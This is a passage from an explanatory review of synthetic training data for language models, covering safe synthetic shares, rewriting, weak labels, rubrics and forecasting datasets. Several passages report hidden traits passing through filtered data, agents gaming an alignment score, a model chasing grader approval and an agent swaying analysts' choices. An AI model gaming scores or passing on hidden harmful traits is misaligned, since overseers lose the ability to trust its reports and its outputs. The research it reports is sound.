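These gains are small, and the researchers tried only one round. The loop was also not fully closed, because each generated passage continued the first 20 tokens of a real passage that the generator had not trained on. About 40 per cent of the "real" collection was children's stories written by OpenAI models. The experiment still shows that a model needn't be stronger than its student to write useful text for it. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the synthetic text plausibly helped by giving the new models some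 variety in place of another pass through the same 100 million words.

### How much synthetic data is safe?

In that experiment, the best mixture was 30 per cent synthetic. Other studies give different figures, partly because they measure different things. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested synthetic shares of up to 50 per cent in models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It found that the safe share rises with the logarithm of model size and depends strongly on the task. On medical tasks, *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026) found that adding 22.7 per cent synthetic data kept performance close to that of real data alone, while adding 90.9 per cent usually lowered it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends 30 to 50 per cent for models that follow instructions and at most 10 per cent for medical, legal or financial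 reasoning, but these figures are advice rather than measurements.

Theory gives a clearer threshold, though only for a simple model. Turgeman and Tirer studied a bell curve fitted to a growing pool of real and synthetic samples that nobody can tell apart. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the estimated mean improves at the same rate as with real data, though its error is larger by a constant factor. Above half, it improves much more slowly. Halving the squared error takes twice as much data when all of it is real, 32 times as much when 90 per cent is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99 per cent is.

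This result assumes that the generator keeps learning from the pool, so its own errors shrink. A generator with a fixed error is worse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that if a fixed share p of the data comes from such a generator, the student's error cannot fall below a floor of about

p² × (the generator's own squared error)

however much data the student receives. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt progress. That sounds alarming, but under the formula above, a share of 0.1 per cent puts the floor at a millionth of the generator's squared error. A developer would need an enormous amount of good data before noticing it. At a share of 50 per cent, the floor is a quarter of the generator's squared error, which matters much sooner.

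The quality of the data matters as well as the quantity. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) examined models trained repeatedly on medical text and images. The models that wrote chest X-ray reports lost vocabulary and medical terms over successive rounds, and did so faster when a smaller share of the reports were real. For images, filtering out poor synthetic examples gave better results than mixing real and synthetic data without filtering, even when only 25 per cent of the data were real.

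### What a quality filter misses

Filters usually check examples one at a time, so they can miss a lack of variety across the whole set. Ten thousand correct Kalamang sentences about fishing would all pass, but a student model trained on them would be unable to discuss a wedding. Removing the strangest examples can reduce variety further, because rare but correct cases often look strange.

Unlike classic collapse, this narrowing doesn't need many rounds of training. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier research most consistently attributes it to post-training, so a generator may have a narrow range before it writes its first training example. Models trained on its output then inherit and amplify the narrowness, according to research cited in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026). Asking for more variety may produce only superficial variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*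 (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics questions and essay feedback from language models with those written by people. Prompts and training meant to increase diversity mostly changed surface features, which would have raised a count of different words, but did little to widen the range of mathematical work that students had to do.

Filters also miss errors that the generator and the checker share, as in the Kalamang round trip. Whether a second model would make different mistakes depends on the domain. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) learned rules that catch one model's typical errors and applied them to other models. The rules carried over well for text summaries, where every model tended to reveal names it should have left out, but poorly for descriptions of molecules, where the models made different mistakes. So a second model is likely to be a better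 check on molecules than on summaries. Shared errors can enter the training set in the first round, and adding more examples from the same generator does not dilute them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A generator may also pass on traits that no reader could find in its output. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. The second team told a model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists, and asked it for its favourite animal. When the chosen animal was the wolf, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to as much as 50.4 per cent.

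However, the effect was fragile. It fell to 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the instruction that accompanied every training example. It also depended on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the model's own parameters, and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable side effect of LoRA. But they could test only open models, and Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

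A later experiment is closer to how developers generate data. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of one Qwen model as teachers, one more willing to accept harm to people to reach a goal and one less willing. Both teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Student models trained on these answers learned the subject about equally well from either teacher, but differed when a test made them choose between a business goal and human safety. One student avoided the harmful option 59 per cent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31 per cent after learning from the other.

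This student was an older Qwen model, but the effect also appeared in students from two other companies' model families. It persisted when another model rewrote the answers. Later training on preference labels reduced the harmful choices, but students of the less cautious teacher still made more of them than students of the unmodified Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data made harmful choices more common. Part of the signal was in the roughly 2 per cent of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training closed 29 per cent of the gap for one student and 60 per cent for another. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and nearly absent in one of their students. Tang and Yen also trained their students through small add-ons, so the experiment doesn't show whether full training would prevent the effect.

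More data may strengthen such transfer. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of the hidden trait in the student rose from 2.0 with 10,000 generated examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Using a different student model doesn't reliably prevent side effects either. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an automated search for datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways auditors find hard to predict, and 72 per cent of the datasets it found had the same side effect on all five other models tested. Because the researchers searched for these datasets, the figure doesn't measure how common such effects are in ordinary synthetic data.

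A developer could choose a generator unrelated to the student, but the student may then gain less from the data. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found that a small Qwen model gained most from data it had written itself, less from data by related models, and least from data by other model families. The number-list experiments also pass on hidden traits most reliably when generator and student share a base model. The most useful generator may therefore also be the most likely to pass on hidden traits.

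### When there are few real data to mix in

Advice about safe shares of synthetic data is hard to apply in a small domain. With 500 good Kalamang sentence pairs, a 30 per cent limit would allow only 214 synthetic pairs, too few to be worth much effort. Generating 50,000 pairs would make the collection 99 per cent synthetic. The developer could make the real pairs a larger share of training by showing them to the student more often, but this would not teach it words missing from those pairs.

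A high synthetic share may still be worthwhile in the first round. A student trained on 500 pairs makes many errors because it has seen so little, and data from an imperfect generator can correct more errors than it introduces. As the student improves, the generator's mistakes become the main limit on further progress. Returning to the original pairs in each round is safer than training only on the latest output. It is also safer to label synthetic pairs so that they can be removed later.

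Developers must also set aside some of the real pairs for testing. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found in experiments with image models that results from small synthetic training sets varied widely, and concluded that developers need to validate such models rigorously against real data. Holding back 200 of the 500 pairs would leave only 300 for training, and a score near 50 per cent on those 200 would still have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, enough to hide a slow decline over several rounds.

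All this assumes that the real data are correct. If many of the 500 pairs are mistranslated, keeping them in the mixture stops the student from drifting from the original collection, but it also preserves the mistakes.

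## Can models turn poor-quality data into good training data?

Data can be poor in different ways, and each needs a different repair. Suppose a developer who wants to build a translator for a medical clinic has three sets of Kalamang data. The first contains field notes that are accurate but garbled and repetitive. The second contains tidy sentence pairs, many with the wrong translation. The third contains a few hundred correct pairs, all from the Bible. Rewriting could fix the field notes, but it would only make the wrong translations read more smoothly. Those need to be corrected or removed, and the Bible pairs need to be supplemented with new sentences about medical topics such as fevers and injections.

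### Rewriting badly written text

Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, tested rewriting low-scoring web pages while building ELMOD, a German and English model with 2.7 billion parameters that can run on a phone (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026, *From Data to Device*). The team first had a language model grade 1.4 million web documents from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They used those grades to train a classifier that takes less compute to run, then scored the whole collection with it. Pages scoring below 2 were often advertisements, activity logs or index pages. From the pages scoring between 1.5 and 2, the team took 84 billion tokens and had Qwen3-8B rewrite each page in the style of an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog.

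They then trained six students on 20 billion tokens each and compared them on German tests of knowledge and reasoning. The student trained on pages that simple rules had rejected did worst, though it still learned something. The student trained on pages that passed the rules did better. Raising the minimum score to 1 made no difference, raising it to 2 helped, and raising it to 3 added nothing more. The student trained only on rewritten pages did as well as the students trained on original pages scoring at least 2 or at least 3.

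This is good evidence that a model can turn mediocre text into good training text. But the rewritten pages came from just below the cut-off, not from among the worst pages. Qwen3-8B is also larger than the student model and had learned from a vast amount of text, so it may have added knowledge that the original pages lacked. The experiment can't separate the effect of this distillation from the benefit of clearer prose.

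An experiment with Portuguese text was less encouraging, because rewriting helped poorer text much less than better text. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite 10 billion tokens of higher-quality web text and 10 billion of lower-quality text, each in four styles. They then continued training an English-centred model of the same size on each collection, with or without the rewrites. On 44 Portuguese tasks, adding rewrites raised the score from 37.7 to 41.0 for the better text, but only from 35.2 to 35.8 for the poorer text. Even with rewrites, the poorer text gave a lower score than the better text did without them.

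Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. The poorer Portuguese pages scored between 0.5 and 2.0 on a similar scale, so they included much worse text than the German pages. The Portuguese students also trained on originals and rewrites together, and they had already learned a lot from English. The most likely explanation is that rewriting recovers content obscured by bad prose but does little for pages that had little content to begin with. However, the Portuguese figures come from single training runs, and a smaller student with 1.1 billion parameters showed no clear pattern.

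Rewriting can also damage true statements. With the better Portuguese text, the student scored 48.2 on general knowledge without rewrites and 44.8 with them, even though its overall score rose. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let e be the share of statements in a collection that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the rewriter corrects, and d the share of right statements that it spoils. After rewriting,

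share wrong = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

A rewriter that makes a poor collection more accurate can make a good one less accurate. Suppose it corrects half of the errors and makes 5 per cent of the correct statements wrong. A collection that starts 20 per cent wrong ends up 14 per cent wrong, but one that starts 2 per cent wrong ends up about 6 per cent wrong.

Ordinary filtering removed more than 80 per cent of the raw Korean web text collected for Mi:dm 2.0, a Korean and English model, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). The developers had a model rewrite some of the discarded documents, then checked the results with the same filters they had used on the original pages. These filters remove harmful, biased or incoherent text, so false but fluent text would probably pass.

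Some poor text may need no repair. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared raw web text with filtered versions of it, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached its lowest prediction error when trained on the raw text. In the German experiment, the worst student was the one trained only on rejected pages, whereas the raw text here also included all the good pages. A model can apparently tolerate a lot of poor text if it is also trained on enough good text, which a small domain lacks.

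### Learning from wrong labels

A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as the translation of a sentence or a verdict that an email is spam. A model can become more accurate than the labels it is trained on if their errors are random. Suppose each label has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Among 25 similar examples, the majority label is right about 98 per cent of the time, and a model that learns the general pattern will follow the majority. Mistakes that the labeller makes consistently don't average out.

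A student that already understands the subject may resist even consistent mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels, then calculated

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

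The performance gap recovered is 0 if the student is no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it is as good as it would have been with entirely correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

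Burns and colleagues argue that the weak labels only need to draw out knowledge the strong model already has. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that the teacher and student may have learned different things. This would explain how a student that is 60 per cent accurate could reach 75 per cent by learning from a teacher that is 70 per cent accurate.

A newer method tries to identify the correct labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate the chance that a weak teacher's answer is correct, using the teacher's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They trained the network on a related dataset with known answers, applied it to the new dataset, where they had no answers, and kept only the labels with the highest estimates. The table gives the percentage of test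 questions each model answered correctly.

| Task and size of student | Teacher | Student before training | After random teacher labels | After selected teacher labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, 4 billion parameters | 52.6 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| General knowledge, 14 billion parameters | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |

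In all three cases, training on the selected labels gave results within a point of training on correct ones. But a random selection of the teacher's labels gave more than 70 per cent of the benefit of correct labels, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new method. This was true even in mathematics, where the teacher could answer hardly any of the test questions.

The table also shows a weakness in Burns and colleagues' formula. The 14-billion-parameter student was far more accurate than its teacher even before training on any labels, and the formula would already give it 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a stricter version that starts from the untrained student's score, so percentages from the two papers are not comparable.

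The method needs correct answers to related questions in the same format. It became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A developer could perhaps train the network on sentence pairs from a better-documented relative of Kalamang, but it is unclear whether the network would then recognise good Kalamang translations.

AI agents have since worked on weak-to-strong training. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days refining the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap between a small teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude model recovered 97 per cent after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports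 that the improvement vanished in production, which suggests that the agents' methods were fitted to the models and data they had practised on. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated.

### Doing without labels

If a model already understands a task, the developer might ignore the bad labels altogether and have the model write its own. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with a method that searches for the set of labels that fits together best. They score a set by

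α × (sum of log P(each label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one idea. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. It also discourages the model from giving every example the same label, which would make the labels predictable but useless. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

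The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does so less often over time.

Llama models trained on the resulting labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. At judging solutions to mathematics problems, their accuracy was 77.0 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent for models trained on correct labels. At spotting common misconceptions, it was 90.9 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent. At judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless, the model trained on its own labels scored 68.0 per cent, and one trained on ordinary human labels scored 65.5 per cent. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On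 average, it matched a version trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

The model's labels contained mistakes, but they were more useful than labels with the same number of random mistakes. This is surprising because random mistakes should be easier to average out. The probable reason is that the model's mistakes followed from its understanding of the task, so the labels still reflected a single idea that it could learn from a limited number of examples.

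Wen and colleagues then designed a task that the method could not solve. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model to label the better poem in each pair. Nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to this preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

These methods can also fail on less artificial tasks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that standard benchmarks are too easy because truth is usually the most obvious difference between their examples. They tested several label-free methods, including one related to Wen and colleagues' search that needs less compute, on public statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by politics even when prompted to judge accuracy.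 Performance also fell when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, and when the data mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. Combining several predictors or adding labelled examples of an easier task helped only sometimes.

Poor-quality data are likely to have all these problems. If a developer used such a method to separate good Kalamang translations from bad ones, it might separate Bible verses from everyday speech instead. The result would look orderly, and someone who didn't know Kalamang would have no reason to doubt it.

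### Writing new examples in languages with little text

When there are too few examples, or the existing ones cover the wrong subjects, the generator has to write new ones. Languages are a useful test because the task can stay the same while the amount of text models have learned from varies widely between languages.

*A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) compared strategies in 11 languages on three tasks: recognising what a user wants, identifying a text's topic and judging its sentiment. Four open models generated 100 examples for each category. The prompt contained a description of the category, ten real examples (in English or the target language), or both. In some strategies, the generator also reviewed its own output and discarded bad examples. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the generated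 examples and compared it with one trained on 100 real examples per category.

With the best strategy for each language, the students trained on generated data fell short by 3.1 F1 points for German, 5.8 for English and 11.5 for Welsh. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a category's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right. The gap was larger for English than for German even though English has far more text, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. The sentiment tests also used a different dataset for each language, which makes small differences between languages hard to interpret.

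Adding a few real examples improved results considerably. Welsh examples generated from category descriptions alone gave a score of 63.2 on the task of recognising what a user wants. Adding ten real Welsh examples per category and a review step raised this to 77.2, compared with 91.5 for 100 real examples. But in Welsh and Azerbaijani, the two languages in which the researchers varied the number of examples, generated examples beyond about 50 or 60 per category helped little, while more real ones generally continued to help. The review step also discarded many Welsh examples, with the smallest Gemma model rejecting 65 per cent of its own for the topic task.

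Models write poorly in some languages. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models on writing simple sentences in ten African languages. Native speakers rated how readable and natural the sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7. In eight languages, at least one model averaged above 5. In Kanuri and Kinande, among the least documented languages in the study, the averages were below 4. Each has roughly 10 million speakers, so the problem is a lack of written data rather than speakers.

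When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for sentences in Kanuri, it wrote good Hausa, a more widely spoken language from the same region. Seven of ten Kanuri-speaking reviewers gave these sentences an average score of 1.4 or less, but three rated GPT-4o above every other model, apparently because they judged the quality of the writing and missed that the language was wrong. Human reviewers can pass bad data if their instructions are unclear or they are careless.

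The researchers tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 5,000 pairs of Kanuri and English sentences, but the average rating of its output fell from 1.55 to 1.18. They rated only 200 sentences from each version, and they used OpenAI's default settings, so better training might have worked. Still, fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs, which is more than many small languages have, didn't make GPT-4o a usable generator.

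The study's main purpose was to train speech recognition models on generated sentences that other models read aloud. For Chichewa, adding 68 hours of this synthetic speech to 34 hours of real recordings cut the share of words the model got wrong from 19.8 to 18.5 per cent on one test and from 35.4 to 33.4 per cent on another. For Dholuo, synthetic speech helped on one test but not on the other.

A student trained on 250 real and 250 synthetic hours of Hausa did about as well as one trained on 500 real hours, but this is weak evidence for the value of synthetic speech. On the largest source of recordings, the error rate was 23.0 per cent with 250 real hours alone, 22.9 per cent with synthetic speech added and 22.5 per cent with 500 real hours. Doubling the real data made so little difference that almost any addition would have come close to matching it.

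Repetition was also a problem. Only 37 per cent of 700,000 Chichewa sentences generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were unique, compared with 86 per cent of 530,400 sentences generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### New questions about old passages

Generated examples may add little even when the generator handles the language well. *Adapting Small Language Models to Low-Resource Domains* (Majhi and Bhattacharya, 2025) used a Hindi dataset about tourism in Varanasi, with about 13,000 question-answer pairs based on 5,244 short passages. Two larger models generated another 37,000 pairs about the same passages. A student model trained on the original data and then on 33,000 of the new pairs scored 0.576 on a hidden test, compared with 0.562 for a student trained on the original data alone. The student trained on the additional pairs did slightly worse on validation data.

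One example suggests why the gain was so small. A passage explains how to get from a railway station to Bhagirath Kund, a pilgrimage site. The original questions are about how far away the site is and how to get there. Both generators produced much the same questions as each other, about the station's former name and whether it was a major junction. These questions are answerable and correct, but less useful to a tourist.

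Aiming synthetic data at a known weakness works much better. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on 100 million tokens of English web text and found nine grammatical patterns on which it did worse than chance. For each pattern, they had GPT-OSS 120B, a large open model from OpenAI, write ordinary-looking documents containing sentences that use it. They then trained a new model with these documents replacing 1 per cent of the web text.

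Scores improved on eight of the nine patterns. The largest gain was on the pattern governing where words like "ever" can appear in sentences with "only", where accuracy rose from 20.9 to 69.4 per cent. The same amount of untargeted synthetic text lowered accuracy on that pattern to 17.0 per cent, so the benefit came from the choice of examples. Accuracy on another pattern rose from 37.2 to 72.3 per cent, with only about 30 example sentences in the collection. Two of the eight improved patterns remained below chance, and the ninth stayed below chance at every dose.

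These gains required a generator that was already far better at English grammar than the student, and researchers who could say exactly which sentences were missing. A Kalamang developer might know that the data lack medical vocabulary, but would still need a generator that could produce the Kalamang word for "fever".

### How much depends on what the generator already knows?

Much of this evidence fits the explanation that a generator can repair or extend data only in a domain it already knows. Generated German was nearly as useful as real German, generated Welsh was less useful, and generated Kanuri was mostly unusable. Label-free training worked for misconceptions and failed for the preference about the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the same idea, proving that methods such as Wen and colleagues' search succeed when the probabilities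 the model assigns before training closely approximate those of the process that produced the real data.

The comparison between languages is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language with little text also tends to have fewer reviewers and less reliable tests, and both the student and the generator will have seen less of it. A controlled experiment would keep the language and student the same and vary only how much of the language the generator had learned.

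"Knowing the domain" can also mean knowing its facts or knowing its language. In the Hindi study, the generators had to be proficient in Hindi, but they didn't need facts about Varanasi because the passages supplied them. The small model in the SEAL experiments could likewise write useful implications of passages on unfamiliar subjects because it was proficient in English. Seed data can thus make up for missing facts more easily than for a lack of proficiency in the language, as the 5,000 Kanuri pairs illustrate.

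The generator doesn't need to have the knowledge itself, either. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the teacher answered only about 4 per cent of the test questions correctly, yet its labels helped a student that was capable of much more. A poor generator may be good enough if training mainly has to bring out something the student has already learned, but that doesn't help in a domain that is new to both models.

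A model doesn't need prior knowledge to produce good training data when a reliable checker exists. AlphaZero, for example, started with only the rules of chess, which were enough to judge its games. Prior knowledge matters most when nothing outside the model can check its outputs.

A counterexample without such a checker would need a domain absent from the generator's training, poor seed data, and a student that learned more from the repaired data than from the same data after ordinary filtering. The Kanuri work comes close but doesn't qualify. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote sentences that were mostly in Kanuri, so the language was not wholly new to models, and the researchers were generating new sentences rather than repairing bad ones.

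An invented language would be a better test. Researchers could write a grammar and a dictionary, produce a large set of correct sentence pairs, and corrupt a known share before giving the set to the generator. They could then count how many errors it corrected and how many it introduced. A generator that had never seen the language would have to work out the rules from the corrupted pairs. This should be possible in principle if the errors were scattered, but not if a word was mistranslated the same way every time.

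## What can models do where answers cannot be checked automatically?

If researchers invented a language, they could count a generator's mistakes in it because they would have written the right answers. Nobody has an answer key for legal advice, essays, business strategy or the choice of a research project. Two competent lawyers can give the same client opposite advice. A program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal memo exist, but that doesn't show the advice is good.

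These fields are hard to check for different reasons. Whether writing is good depends partly on the reader. A weak legal argument may win because the other side made a mistake. A company learns how its chosen strategy turned out but not how the alternative would have done, and it may take years to learn whether a research idea was good. Expert judgement is often the best standard available, but experts disagree, which makes it hard to measure how good a checker is. If two experts agree on 75 per cent of cases, a checker that agrees with one of them on 75 per cent may be as good as an expert.

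In place of an automatic checker, developers can use a written scoring guide, another model's opinion or an outcome that arrives later.

### Scoring answers with a rubric

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should do. In the method of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own rubric. A model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward for reinforcement learning is a weighted average:

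reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. A math problem with a known answer is the special case where the only criterion is that the answer matches.

Suppose a model must advise a tenant who faces eviction, and a rubric gives the advice 5 points for naming the right law, 3 for stating the deadline to respond and 2 for explaining the options in plain language. The main attraction of rubrics is that "Does the advice state the deadline?" is much easier to judge than "Is this good advice?" *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that rubrics can help even where a program can check the answer. A check of the final answer ignores the reasoning, which was STaR's weakness, whereas a rubric can penalise bad steps. The survey describes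 one project in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

Later work tries to extend the same idea. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics shaped by subject experts to give agents frequent rewards, since a single reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which steps helped. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries to exploit the gap between a model's ability to verify an answer and its ability to produce one.

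A rubric can be accurate on every criterion and still misjudge the work as a whole. A memo that names the right law in plain language but omits the deadline scores 0.7, yet the tenant may lose their home. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a milder case, in which Epoch AI's staff graded models on the organisation's own work. The leading models met 65 per cent of the rubric items on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

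Training makes these gaps worse. If the grading model can't identify the real deadline, it may give the 3 points for any date stated confidently, and the student will learn to supply one. The student may also learn to mention everything a rubric might list.

Even random grading errors inflate the scores of top-rated answers. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores two points above average is then, in expectation, only one point better than average, and the other point is luck. Filtering by score therefore improves quality less than it raises scores. During training, the student can also learn to produce features the grader overrates, such as length or a confident tone, so its score may keep rising after its quality stops improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s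 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something similar of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is his impression, and he doesn't measure the effect.

### Asking a model which answer is better

A developer can also ask a model to choose between two answers, or score each one, without a rubric. This is inexpensive, and the model can respond to strengths and faults that no rubric lists. How far to trust the model's judgments depends heavily on what information it has.

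Models can easily compare an answer with a known one. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) needed a judge that would accept "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" where the reference answer was "Geoffrey Hinton". They used a small Qwen model during training and a larger Llama model for the final tests. The two models agreed on about 97 per cent of answers, and manual checks found their judgements correct at least 95 per cent of the time.

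Without a reference answer, a model acting as judge has to rely on its own knowledge and preferences, which it may share with the model it is judging. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models are no less biased towards their own work and can be more biased. Using a different model as judge helps, but that judge may also favour a model trained on output from the judge's related models. Researchers call this preference leakage.

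Human reviewers can lean towards the model's opinion too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86 per cent of the time. Because the agent's preference was assigned at random, the merits of the options can't explain so high a figure. A developer who wants independent labels should therefore have reviewers decide before they see the model's opinion.

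### Letting events supply the answer

Forecasts can be checked against actual events, so grading them doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A prediction of who will be a country's prime minister next year can't be checked until then, but developers can avoid most of the wait by having a model predict events that happened after its training ended, because the outcomes are already known but were not in its training data.

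Existing human-written questions were poor training data for this purpose. Most came from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where questions were few and leaned towards subjects such as American politics. Most also had a yes-or-no answer, so a model that reasoned badly would still be rewarded about half the time. Chandak and colleagues wanted open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, asked shortly before parliament voted in July 2025.

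OpenForesight is a dataset of forecasting questions made from 248,321 English-language articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, wrote up to three questions per article, each with background, rules for deciding the outcome, and a short answer copied from the article. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked that the article supported the answer and that the question was about the future. It then chose the best question from each article and rewrote any passage that gave the answer away. The final dataset kept 7 per cent of the original questions.

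| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek-V3 | 744,963 |
| Passed the validity check | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
| After removing unsuitable answer types, mainly numbers | 62,279 |
| Outcome known only after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Leaked answers were the most serious fault. More than 40 per cent of the selected questions contained the answer, even though the instructions forbade it. Llama 4 Maverick fixed or rejected about 90 per cent of these, and a simple text search caught the rest. When Chandak and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved its forecasting, and training on only 10,000 questions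 that had passed every filter improved it more.

The reward also needed care. The model had to give an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. One scoring rule, adapted from the Brier score used in forecasting, gives

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if it is wrong

A model maximises its expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, an honest report scores p² on average, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance scores only 0.01. Models trained with this scoring rule alone stopped attempting hard questions, answering "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers added one point for a right answer, which raised the expected score for the same guess to 0.11. Reporting the true chance still gave the highest expected score, and "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers.

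The final model also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and could read relevant news up to a month before each outcome. The researchers tested it on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, taken from outlets they had not used for training. It beat GPT-OSS 120B, which has about 15 times as many parameters, by the Brier rule, although some larger models gave more right answers. It also had the highest accuracy on an outside set of 86 questions. Training on OpenForesight raised the accuracy of a Llama model of the same size by 25 percentage points.

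This is strong evidence that a model can make good training data for a task whose answers nobody can check on demand. DeepSeek-V3 only turned finished events into questions, and the articles supplied the outcomes, so this isn't distillation of forecasting skill. As with instruction backtranslation, the new information came from outside the generator. But the method can only cover events that news outlets report. Some outlets report events late, which makes questions about those events easier because earlier articles may already contain the answer. The researchers also left out long written forecasts of how a situation may develop because they didn't know how to grade them.

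### Can models write and settle forecasting questions?

Questions about events that haven't happened yet are harder to write, because no article contains the answer yet. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tried to automate writing such questions. The questions were meant to test forecasters but could also be used to train them.

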